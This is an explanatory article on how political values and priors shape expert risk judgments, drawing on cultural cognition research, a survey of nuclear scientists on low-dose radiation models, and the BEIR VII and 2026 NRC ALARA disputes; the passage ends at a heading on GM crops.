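# Ideological priors in expert panels that assess emerging technology risks

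## How political values can enter an expert's risk estimate

An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess a risk, either as a committee or separately. Governments and companies turn to such panels when a technology is too new to have an accident record, such as a reactor of untried design, a crop with a newly inserted gene, a scheme to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, or an AI system more capable than today's. Many panels use expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting estimates, often probabilities, from experts when data are lacking.

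Specialists who answer the same question often disagree, and sometimes the disagreement follows their politics. Researchers describe those politics by political ideology or by cultural worldview. Political ideology is a person's place, usually self-reported, on a scale from liberal to conservative. A cultural worldview is a person's preferences about how to order society, such as how much authority some people should hold over others. When either one correlates with specialists' estimates of danger, the reason is sometimes that their values shaped the estimates. But several other processes can produce the same correlation, and in most of them nobody has misread any evidence.

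Psychologists and political scientists have developed these distinctions mainly through surveys and experiments on members of the public, without observing sitting panels. Their research provides concepts for studying experts more than findings about them.

### Five routes from politics to an estimate

Suppose twenty specialists each estimate the chance that a new technology will cause a serious accident within thirty years. The liberals' estimates average 30% and the conservatives' average 10%.

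Experts who disagree about a risk after reading the same evidence may have started from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence under discussion. For example, two engineers reading the same safety study may have spent twenty years forming opposite opinions about how companies behave under commercial pressure and how well inspectors do their work. One therefore expects hidden faults, while the other expects testing to reveal most faults. A prior that varies with a person's political ideology or cultural worldview is an ideological prior. It can be reasonable, since past cover-ups and past false alarms are both evidence, and a person may know more about one than the other.

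Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) define it as people being more likely to arrive at the conclusions they want to arrive at. The legal scholar Dan Kahan writes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) that the process is unconscious. An expert who reasons this way would sincerely deny it, so asking panel members whether their politics influenced them is a weak check.

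Experts can also agree on the probability of harm and still give different verdicts. If two toxicologists both put it at 5%, one may write "unsafe" and the other "safe" because they disagree about whether missing a danger is worse than imposing a needless ban. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". How bad each error would be depends on values, and philosophers dispute whether scientists can or should keep such judgments out of their conclusions.

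Political values can also influence which career a person chooses. A student who worries about industrial pollution may choose ecology, and one who admires large engineering projects may choose nuclear engineering. Each then acquires a discipline's methods, an employer and colleagues. Twenty years later, their risk estimates correlate with their politics, but their training or employer may explain most of that correlation. Comparing liberals and conservatives within one discipline and one type of employer only partly separates these influences, because politics may have affected which discipline and employer they chose.

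Finally, the organisers of a panel can create a correlation between politics and risk estimates by choosing its members. Liberals and conservatives in a field might be equally likely to think a technology dangerous. But a convenor who wants a lively debate might invite ten critics from environmental groups, most of them liberal, and ten defenders from industry, most of them conservative. Liberals on that panel would then tend to give higher risk estimates than conservatives, even though the two groups do not differ in the field as a whole.

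These processes can operate together, and they call for different remedies. Wider recruitment may correct a lopsided panel, but it will not stop a member from discounting unwelcome data. Asking members for a probability instead of a verdict helps when they disagree about how serious an error would be, but does little when they began with different priors.

### Why a correlation does not prove bias

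Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far two people can remain apart without either making a mistake. It is easiest to apply in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

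prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose a new study's result is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A doubtful expert who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should multiply those odds by 3 to get 1 to 3, which is 25%. A worried expert who started at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should end at 27 to 1, which is about 96%. Both have read the study correctly and given it the same weight, but they still disagree by 71 percentage points and would take opposite sides in a survey.

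Further evidence would bring the two experts' estimates closer together, but slowly. After four independent studies of this strength, the doubtful expert would reach 90%, the worried expert's starting estimate. Many questions about emerging technologies have far fewer than four independent studies, so priors can largely determine a panel's answers for years.

Bias enters when the weight given to the evidence depends on the conclusion. If the doubtful expert finds the result unwelcome, and for that reason treats the study as worthless, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and the estimate stays at 10%. Yet an observer who sees only the final 10% cannot tell this expert from someone who began lower and took the study fully into account:

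| Expert | Prior | Prior odds | Weight given to the study | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, weighs the study correctly | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Worried, weighs the study correctly | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Doubtful, dismisses an unwelcome result | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Very doubtful, weighs the study correctly | 3.6% | 1 to 27 | 3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

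A record of estimates before and after the study would not be enough to show bias, because the expert who stayed at 10% may have found a real flaw in the method. It would show bias if the same expert accepted the same method in a study that found the technology safe.

Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning by what determines the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives to new evidence. A Bayesian reasoner sets it using criteria that tend toward the truth, such as sample size or measurement quality. A person with confirmation bias sets it according to what they already believe, and a person engaged in politically motivated reasoning sets it according to their political predispositions. Those predispositions usually shaped the existing belief too, so a person who seems loyal to a belief may instead be loyal to a group, a pattern Kahan calls spurious confirmation bias.

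### Cultural cognition and its scales

In the early 1980s, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed a cultural theory of risk, which offers an influential explanation of why people might have a political stake in a factual question, such as whether buried nuclear waste leaks. Its premise, as Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, is that people form beliefs about society's dangers that reflect and reinforce their commitment to some ideal form of social order. Calling an industry dangerous also implies that the people who run it need restraint. People who think well of commerce and established authority have reason to resist that message, while those who blame both for inequality have reason to welcome it.

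Kahan and colleagues turned the theory into a programme of surveys and experiments. Cultural cognition is their term for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural worldview. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) describes the two dimensions on which the group measures worldviews, both based on Douglas and Wildavsky's framework. Hierarchy–egalitarianism concerns whether rank and authority should differ between kinds of people. Individualism–communitarianism concerns whether people should look after themselves or society should collectively secure their welfare. Participants are scored on each dimension by how strongly they agree with statements such as that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, or that government interferes too much in everyday life.

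Researchers often compare people at two opposite corners of the grid: hierarchical individualists, who tend to rate the dangers of industry as low, and egalitarian communitarians, who tend to rate them as high. A single liberal-to-conservative scale captures much of the same difference. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, few people define themselves by an ideology, but they do care about the groups they belong to. In its account, political and cultural outlook don't cause the difference but indicate which groups those are, and cultural outlook is the better indicator. The scales were designed for Americans and predict risk perceptions less well in other countries, which limits their use for an international panel.

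### The fictitious-expert study

The best-known experiment in this tradition tested whom people count as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2010; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman wanted to explain why the public disagrees so persistently about facts on which scientists largely agree. In their survey of 1,500 American adults, people with different worldviews held different beliefs about what most scientists think on climate change, nuclear waste disposal and the carrying of concealed handguns. They then used the experiment to investigate why these beliefs differed.

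For the climate question, the researchers invented Robert Linden, a meteorology professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a Harvard doctorate and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Every participant who judged Linden saw these credentials. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to read a passage in which he described global warming as either a high risk or a low one. Participants then rated on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed that he was an expert on the subject.

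When Linden called the risk high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When he called it low, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. Participants divided similarly over the fictional experts on nuclear waste and handguns. Kahan (2016) interprets the result in Bayesian terms, arguing that participants changed the likelihood ratio they gave the same evidence, counting it for or against a scientific consensus depending on whether its conclusion suited their group.

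Random assignment means that Linden's credentials cannot explain the difference between the two versions. But the participants were lay people who could not check Linden's claims and had only a short biography and a short passage to go on. A climatologist can examine the data behind a surprising paper, and knows other climatologists whose respect depends on getting such things right. Training might therefore weaken the effect, but it might also make a specialist better at finding fault with unwelcome results. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), Kahan's companion essay, lists the interaction between such reasoning and expert judgment among the field's unsettled questions, and researchers have since tested this in experiments on judges and data analysts.

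### Priors and heuristics as rival explanations

Critics reply that the experiment can produce this result even if participants have no motive to favor either answer. Suppose a participant is already 90% sure that the danger is real and, from the biography alone, thinks there is an 80% chance that Linden is a true expert. Suppose also that true experts get such questions right 90% of the time and impostors 50% of the time. If Linden says the danger is real, Bayes' rule raises the participant's confidence that he is an expert to 87%. If he says it is not, that confidence falls to 59%. The participant has not applied a double standard, because a source who contradicts what one has good reason to believe is, on the available evidence, more likely to be a poor source.

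Random assignment does not remove this difficulty. The experimenters randomly assigned Linden's conclusion but could not assign the participants' politics, and people with different politics start with different beliefs. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand conclude that the standard study designs often undermine the causal claims researchers base on them.

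Another version of the objection appeals to heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make quick judgments. For example, people tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. On this view, someone who rejects Linden has simply not thought hard enough, and more reflection would correct the error.

Kahan accepts part of the argument about priors. *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, a Cultural Cognition Project post on method, agrees that a failure to change one's mind shows nothing by itself, because a person can credit contrary evidence and still hold a strong belief with slightly less confidence. People who have heard the arguments many times may also have good reason to learn nothing from hearing them again. A valid test, on this view, has to show that people weigh the same piece of evidence differently when its political meaning changes. Kahan's model also holds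 that people should multiply their prior by the likelihood ratio without letting the prior influence that ratio. This rule is sound for a table of measurements, whose quality a reader can inspect, but much less convincing for testimony, which is what the fictitious-expert study used, because the plausibility of what a stranger says is a fair clue to the stranger's reliability.

Kahan (2013) offers experimental evidence against the view that political bias comes from mental shortcuts. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a tempting answer is wrong. Conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, and the people who scored highest were the most likely to fit their reading of evidence to their ideology. If that holds generally, expert panels may be especially prone to this bias, because their members are presumably reflective people. But it may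 not hold, since Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, found little evidence that analytic thinking magnifies political bias when people update their beliefs. Cultural cognition theory also implied that telling the public about a scientific consensus would drive the two sides further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), a reply to Kahan's criticism of their own work, van der Linden and colleagues write that this has by and large not happened.

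Newer experiments try to control for participants' priors. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) summarises one by the economist Michael Thaler. Participants first gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them which it was. Because participants considered both messages equally likely, the message gave them no information about whether the source was honest. They still trusted the source more when its message moved them in the direction they liked. Priors cannot explain that result, so motivated reasoning does exist among lay people, at least with artificial messages of this sort.

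Little and Nunnari used realistic information in their test, which relied on a different property of Bayes' rule: the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. They showed Americans real ballot propositions, along with party endorsements and reasons for or against. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. If party loyalty had affected how participants interpreted the reasons, the endorsement should have had a greater effect when it came before the reasons than when it came after them, but it did not.

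In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue for the proposition expressed an intention to support it at the ballot about 7% more often than those who had to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start, which suggests that having a case to make changed how they read the information. The participants were again ordinary citizens, but their situation resembles that of a specialist who has testified for one side of a public controversy and then joins a panel to assess the evidence. If the result carries over to experts, a panel member's history of advocacy may be a better warning sign than the member's party.

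### Does one political side update less than the other?

Psychologists have also long disagreed about whether some political groups resist evidence more than others. Some hold that conservatives are more rigid, others that both sides are about equally rigid, and others that people at the political extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) addressed this dispute in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and agree on how to test their dispute. The team included scholars who had published in favour of each position, and a moderator who had published for none of them ran the analyses.

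The team listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research and discarded every one that any member thought flawed or slanted, which left only belief updating in response to evidence. They then tested statements on about 2,000 people to find balanced pairs. One pair consisted of the claims that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, 6,181 American participants each saw one statement from a pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it from a source that both sides trusted about equally, and rated it again.

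Most people moved toward the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals moved by 14.7 and conservatives by 12.8. Across both studies, being one standard deviation more conservative was associated with about one point less updating, or slightly under. Being one standard deviation closer to either political extreme was associated with 1.0 to 1.5 points less. People's views on specific economic and social issues, as opposed to the label they gave themselves, did not significantly predict updating. The collaborators agreed that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group was especially rigid, it was the far right. They also agreed that the effects were below the usual threshold for a small effect and had doubtful practical value.

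The result is evidence against a general rule that either conservatives or liberals on a panel will be the ones who ignore data. It does not show that people are free of motivated reasoning. The main analysis combined statements that favoured the left with statements that favoured the right, so if each side had resisted the other's evidence equally, the average difference between them would have been close to zero. The study also measured how many points a rating moved, which is an imperfect guide to the weight a person gives to evidence. For example, an expert who goes from 10% to 25% moves 15 points and one who goes from 90% to 96% moves 6, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to equally strong evidence. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that ratings near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and they caution that their sample covers one country in 2022. They expect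 stronger links between ideology and rigidity in narrower settings, such as an issue on which one political group feels especially strongly.

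## Nuclear scientists and radiation safety standards

Researchers have directly questioned scientists about radiation safety, a narrow issue on which political groups have long felt strongly. Most of the evidence comes from mail surveys that scientists answered alone. One episode involves a sitting panel, a US National Academy of Sciences committee whose membership became the subject of a political dispute.

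### Three models of low-dose risk

Large doses of ionizing radiation, the kind energetic enough to damage DNA, cause cancer. The effect of small doses, such as those nuclear workers receive in an ordinary year, is much harder to measure. Regulators therefore estimate that effect with a dose-response model, a curve showing the extra cancer risk at each dose. They fit the curve to data from higher doses and extend it to lower ones.

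Scientists have debated three models of how risk depends on radiation dose. In the linear no-threshold model, extra risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. If 100 units add one percentage point to a person's risk of cancer, 10 units add a tenth of a point and 1 unit adds a hundredth. In the threshold model, radiation does no appreciable harm below a certain dose. If the threshold is 20 units, a person who receives 10 has essentially the same risk as someone who receives none. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm per unit than large ones, so 10 units add more than a tenth of a point.

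Cancer is so common that it is hard to tell which dose-response curve is right at low doses of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers, a category that excludes leukemia and other blood cancers. In a group of 100,000 people, that would be 20,000 deaths, and chance alone would typically move the total by more than 100 in either direction. If a small dose of radiation caused another 50 deaths, a study of that group could not detect them. Differences in smoking and diet make such deaths even harder to detect. Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, cancer deaths and illness rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligray, which for gamma rays equals 10 rem. Below that, statistical noise increasingly hides any effect. The US limit for workers is 5 rem a year.

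The choice of model affects how much governments spend. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) cites a government estimate that the cost of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion if the government cut the permitted public exposure from 100 millirem a year to less than 10. Many supporters of nuclear programmes argue that the linear model overstates the danger, while critics reply that it understates it.

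### What scientists believed and what they recommended

Barke and colleagues surveyed two groups from opposite sides of this debate. The first was the scientific and technical staff of four US Department of Energy laboratories. Sandia and Los Alamos work on nuclear weapons, while Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest normally do not. The second was the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy organisation that has campaigned on nuclear issues since 1969. Slightly more than half of the people contacted in each group replied. The researchers kept only respondents with a master's degree or doctorate, which left 872 laboratory scientists and 865 Union members. Sandia paid for the data collection, and its own staff were among those surveyed.

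The questionnaire described the low-dose data as statistically inconclusive and showed the three curves on a graph. Respondents then chose which curve they thought was most likely correct and which they thought regulators should assume when setting public safety standards. The two questions separate beliefs about radiation from judgments about how cautious to be.

| Model | Laboratories: most likely | Laboratories: for standards | Union members: most likely | Union members: for standards |
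|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 27.5% | 47.7% | 15.8% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12.0% | 43.2% | 21.1% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 12.1% | 21.4% | 12.3% |

In both groups, more scientists believed the threshold model than any other, but far fewer wanted regulators to rely on it. Many made what Barke and colleagues call a precautionary shift, recommending a standard that assumes more danger than they believed most likely. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the Union members made this shift, while fewer than 1% of either group shifted toward assuming less danger. Barke and colleagues found the similarity remarkable, given the groups' large political differences. *Reconciling scientists' beliefs about radiation risks and social norms* (2007), the version of the study published in the journal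 *Risk Analysis*, also describes the precautionary tendency as pervasive in both groups.

Union members shifted more than laboratory scientists did. From the first question to the second, support for the supralinear model rose 26 percentage points among Union members and 15 points among laboratory scientists. Some Union members had no room to shift because they already believed the most alarming of the three models.

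The groups also differed by more than 22 points on whether the threshold model was most likely, a factual question whose answer should not depend on how bad a mistake would be. Political values and training may both have contributed to that gap. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory sample and 11% of the Union sample, while life scientists made up 4% and 29%, respectively. Barke and colleagues' statistical models explain only the shift from belief to recommendation, so they cannot show why the beliefs differed.

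The wording of the question may have inflated support for the threshold model. The questionnaire described the model as a "quadratic relationship" with minimal effects below some threshold. On a purely quadratic curve, risk falls steeply as the dose falls but reaches zero only at zero dose. Scientists who thought small doses were slightly harmful could therefore have chosen the same answer as those who thought them harmless.

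A scientist can make a precautionary shift without abandoning the evidence. Suppose a physicist gives the threshold model a 60% chance of being right, the linear model 30% and the supralinear model 10%. The threshold model is the most likely, but a standard based on it has a 40% chance of exposing people to a risk it doesn't account for. Whether to guard against that risk depends on how the physicist weighs additional cancers against the cost of stricter rules, which is a case of inductive risk. It also depends on how confident the physicist is in the threshold model. A colleague who is 95% sure of it would give the same answer to the factual question but have much less reason to shift.

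Barke and colleagues did not ask respondents how confident they were. If scientists with certain political values shifted more often, they may have cared more about preventing cancers, or they may have been less sure of the threshold model. Lower confidence in the model would be an ideological prior that the factual question was too coarse to reveal.

### Which values predicted a precautionary shift

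Barke and colleagues used logistic regression to find out who shifted. This method estimates how each characteristic is associated with the odds of a choice when the others are held constant. They measured values on scales from 1 to 7. For an egalitarian index, they averaged respondents' agreement with three statements: that corporations and the rich should bear more of the tax burden, that society needs a "fairness revolution", and that big corporations and government cause most of the harm in society. Respondents also placed themselves between strongly liberal and strongly conservative in a separate question.

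Other indices measured how willing respondents were to impose risks on people for the benefit of society, how much they preferred to leave technical decisions to experts, and how much they prioritized the economy over the environment. The researchers also measured "scientific optimism", the view that science is objective and the best way to understand nature, and whether respondents thought scientific knowledge grows gradually or changes through revolutions. The models also included age, gender, field and which of the two groups a person belonged to.

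The table gives the odds ratio for each additional point on a scale. A ratio above 1 means that people who scored higher were more likely to make the shift, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | From threshold to supralinear | From threshold to linear | From linear to supralinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian index | 1.35* | 0.96 | 1.38* |
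| Conservative ideology | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to impose risks | 0.73* | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Preference for expert decisions | 0.78* | 0.73* | 1.03 |
| Economy over environment | 0.78* | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Scientific optimism | 1.18 | 1.16* | 0.69* |
| Belief that science changes by revolutions | 1.27* | 1.07 | 1.31* |

Among scientists who believed the threshold model and recommended either that model or the supralinear one, about 31% chose the supralinear model. Each additional point on the egalitarian index was associated with 1.35 times the odds of that choice, so a one-point increase would raise the share to 38%. The average Union member scored about 1.5 points higher on the index than the average laboratory scientist, a difference that would raise the share from 31% to 41%. The association is noticeable, but there were many exceptions among both egalitarians and their opponents.

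Egalitarian values had no detectable association with the smaller step from the threshold model to the linear one. Regulators in the United States and abroad already used the linear model, so a scientist could recommend it out of respect for established practice. Scientific optimists were more likely to take this step, and those who began with the linear model were more likely to keep it, a pattern Barke and colleagues call a "migration to the middle". Egalitarian scientists were more likely to recommend the supralinear model, which meant asking regulators to go beyond their existing assumption.

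The researchers estimated 39 associations, one for each combination of 13 characteristics and three possible shifts, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. The egalitarian result is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared both among scientists who started from the threshold model and among those who started from the linear one. The finding for the linear group needs some caution, though, because the survey's percentages imply that about 270 scientists believed the linear model and gave a definite recommendation, whereas the regression lists 358.

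Field and age, which have no obvious political content, also mattered. The odds of making the largest shift were almost twice as high for life scientists as for physical scientists, and about 30% lower with ten additional years of age. With values, age and field held constant, working for a laboratory or belonging to the Union made no detectable difference.

Together, all the characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in whether scientists shifted. This figure is a pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits than one with no predictors, so it is only roughly comparable to a share of variance. Barke and colleagues cite it against critics who believe political values overwhelm scientific advice. It suggests that values leave most of the variation unexplained, even in a bitter controversy. But the figure describes differences in caution among people who had already given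 the same factual answer. It does not measure how much values affect the conclusion of a committee, whose members may also disagree about the facts.

### Why left–right ideology dropped out

Liberal and conservative scientists differed in how cautious they were. When Barke and colleagues entered political ideology without the other values, it had a modest but significant effect in every model. The effect disappeared only when they added the other measures, which is why ideology was not significant in any of these regressions.

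An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 liberal scientists are egalitarians, compared with 20 of 100 conservative scientists. Suppose also that 60% of egalitarians and 40% of non-egalitarians make a precautionary shift, whether they are liberal or conservative. Then 56 liberals and 44 conservatives shift, a gap of 12 percentage points. But there is no gap between liberal and conservative egalitarians, or between liberal and conservative non-egalitarians.

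A regression that includes both political ideology and values estimates whether a liberal and a conservative with the same views on equality, environmental regulation and the role of experts would still differ. If the estimated difference is near zero, a survey taken at one time cannot show how ideology and egalitarianism are related. People who care about equality may come to call themselves liberals, in which case the label adds no information once their values are known. Alternatively, people who already think of themselves as liberals may adopt other liberals' opinions about taxes and corporations, and holding those opinions constant would then remove part of ideology's influence.

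When two measures overlap, few people score high on one and low on the other, which makes the separate effect of each harder to estimate. For the shift from the threshold to the supralinear model, the result for ideology is compatible with anything from about 12% lower to 28% higher odds for each point of conservatism. By contrast, adding ideology to the models hardly changed the effect of the egalitarian index. This agrees with the Cultural Cognition Project's view that cultural outlook is a better indicator than a liberal or conservative label. Yet the statements in the index are themselves political. In the United States, wanting to shift taxes onto corporations and the rich is a left-wing position. The survey therefore indicates that specific political values predicted caution better than a general label did.

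The same problem affects *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991), an earlier report that Sandia commissioned for the Department of Energy. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed scientists, environmentalists, business people, state legislators and the general public in Colorado and New Mexico. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The researchers averaged each person's ratings of the risks of storing and transporting nuclear waste, then estimated which attitudes were associated with that average.

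Ideology strongly predicted perceived risk among the 86 legislators in the analysis. Conservatives saw less danger, and a difference of one standard deviation in ideology was associated with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in perceived risk. Among 907 scientists, ideology had no detectable association with perceived risk. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues suggest that views on nuclear waste don't follow the usual political divisions, except among legislators, who work within those divisions every day.

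But some of the attitudes held constant in the analysis were very close to perceived risk itself, such as beliefs about whether existing technology could reduce the risks of nuclear waste to acceptable levels and whether the only solution was to stop producing the waste. If conservative scientists thought waste less dangerous because they had more faith in the technology, controlling for that faith would leave no difference in perceived risk to attribute to ideology.

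The report's results for the general public depend heavily on the method. In a direct comparison, Republicans rated every stage of nuclear waste management as less risky than Democrats did. But in the regression that included all the other attitudes, ideology had no detectable association with the public's perception of risk either. Party and ideology are different measures, but the gap between the parties is a reason not to conclude from the regression alone that nuclear waste was politically neutral among the public. The same caution applies to the regression result for scientists.

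### Discipline and employer

Field of research and place of work also predicted how dangerous scientists thought nuclear technology was. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) analysed the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists perceived greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stronger environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

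Independently of their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories. An employee of a nuclear laboratory may learn how well its safeguards work, may absorb colleagues' opinions, or may have taken the job because they never found nuclear technology very frightening. Practical knowledge of safeguards is a reason to include the employee on a panel, while the other two possibilities are reasons to balance the employee with someone from elsewhere.

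Barke, Jenkins-Smith and the psychologist Paul Slovic also found in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) that women scientists saw substantially more risk in nuclear technologies than men did. Differences in scientific training or in attitudes to nature and technology did not account for the gap. The effects of gender and field were additive, and both women and life scientists tended to perceive greater risks. A panel of male engineers and a panel of female biologists could therefore be expected to disagree about nuclear waste even if their members had similar political views.

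These three studies do not independently confirm one another, because they probably used a single survey. The 1993 paper's sample was exactly the same size as the 1991 report's, and the other two studies both drew on members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states have large nuclear facilities and long-running disputes over waste, so scientists there may have had firmer opinions than scientists elsewhere.

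Research on American elites more broadly has produced inconsistent findings about ideology and risk perception. Barke and colleagues cite Plutzer, Maney and O'Connor's *Ideology and Elites' Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (1998) among the evidence that scientists, like lay people, connect technological risks with political and social values. They cite Rothman and Lichter's *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987) as a contrary case. The 1991 and 2006 analyses show that a study's findings on ideology can depend heavily on which other attitudes the researchers control for, so counting the studies for and against would not be very informative.

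### The dispute over the BEIR VII committee

Since 1972, committees of the National Academy of Sciences have periodically reviewed the biological effects of ionizing radiation (BEIR). In 1997 Congress asked the academy to reassess the evidence on low doses, and the academy began to appoint a seventh committee, BEIR VII.

According to Barke and colleagues, critics of nuclear power argued that the academy had stacked the committee with supporters of looser safety rules, that the public had too little opportunity to comment, and that some nominees had not disclosed conflicts of interest. Professional affiliation also aroused suspicion. The Health Physics Society, an association of radiation protection specialists, maintained that the linear model overestimated risks, and some advocates of stricter standards dismissed the society as "a labor union for the nuclear industry".

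The academy made modest changes to the membership, and the committee published its report in 2005. It concluded that, despite remaining uncertainties, the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger. A committee chosen to relax the rules would not be expected to reach this conclusion. The late changes in membership may have influenced the outcome, or the critics may have misjudged how the original nominees would respond to the evidence. Barke and colleagues do not report the members' political values or their opinions before they met, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

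The committee's conclusion also differs from the majority view in Barke and colleagues' survey, in which 59% of scientists thought the threshold model most likely. Most respondents were physicists, engineers or others who did not specialise in the health effects of radiation. They answered a questionnaire, while the committee spent years reviewing studies. A large survey of people with scientific degrees can therefore be a poor substitute for a small group with the relevant expertise, even when the survey represents a wider range of political views.

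### The linear model under review in 2025 and 2026

The controversy continued after BEIR VII. In February 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop basing its rules on the linear model, partly on the grounds that small doses of radiation are good for people, a hypothesis known as hormesis. The NRC rejected the petitions in August 2021, noting that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

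President Donald Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the rule that operators must keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, a nuclear plant or hospital must keep exposure below the legal dose limits and reduce it further wherever that is reasonable. Trump's order called the linear model "flawed", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, and he told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

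In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abandon ALARA but keep the linear model. It found that no alternative model had enough scientific support to replace the linear one, and that there was no scientific consensus on a threshold below which radiation does not cause cancer. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. The president had asked the NRC to consider fixed limits of a kind that would require a known threshold. The NRC therefore decided that the evidence did not support such limits for cancer.

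The NRC bases its case against ALARA on how people have applied it, saying that operators have come to feel obliged to adopt every available means of reducing exposure, at considerable expense and however small the benefit. It proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", which would require more precautions as doses approach the legal limits. McDermott (2026), in the Associated Press article *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the commission is "just removing the ambiguity". The main dose limits would stay the same, although operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, has already stopped using ALARA.

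The NRC largely kept its scientific assumption but changed its judgment about how much caution to require, the two matters that Barke and colleagues asked about. When it rejected the petitions in 2021, it defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. It now says that this description is still accurate but that practice has departed from it. Because a presidential instruction came between the two decisions, the change is poor evidence about the personal values of the agency's scientists. It does show that a government can substantially alter a safety policy without persuading its experts to change their view of the hazard.

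The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the proposal. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, it defends the linear model as scientifically established and points out that the NRC has confirmed the science behind it. Two decades earlier, only 21% of the Union members Barke and colleagues surveyed thought the linear model was the most likely to be correct, and nearly half preferred the threshold model. Anyone who appoints a panel member to represent an organisation's position should therefore check whether that person shares it.

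The public could comment on the NRC's proposal until 31 August 2026. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, listed 31 December as the expected publication date for the final rule. By September it had changed the date to 17 February 2027.

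## Scientific committees on genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA breeders have altered directly, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. Farmers have grown them commercially since the mid-1990s, and scientists still disagree about how to judge their safety. The disagreement looks political from outside because environmental groups are prominent among the critics and large companies among the defenders. Researchers have mostly recorded GM crop experts' disciplines, employers and funding. They do not appear to have measured the experts' political ideology directly, whereas Barke and colleagues did so in their radiation survey. The evidence comes from interviews with individual scientists, an analysis of published articles, and the work of two sitting committees, one in the United States and one in Norway.

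### How Scandinavian scientists divided

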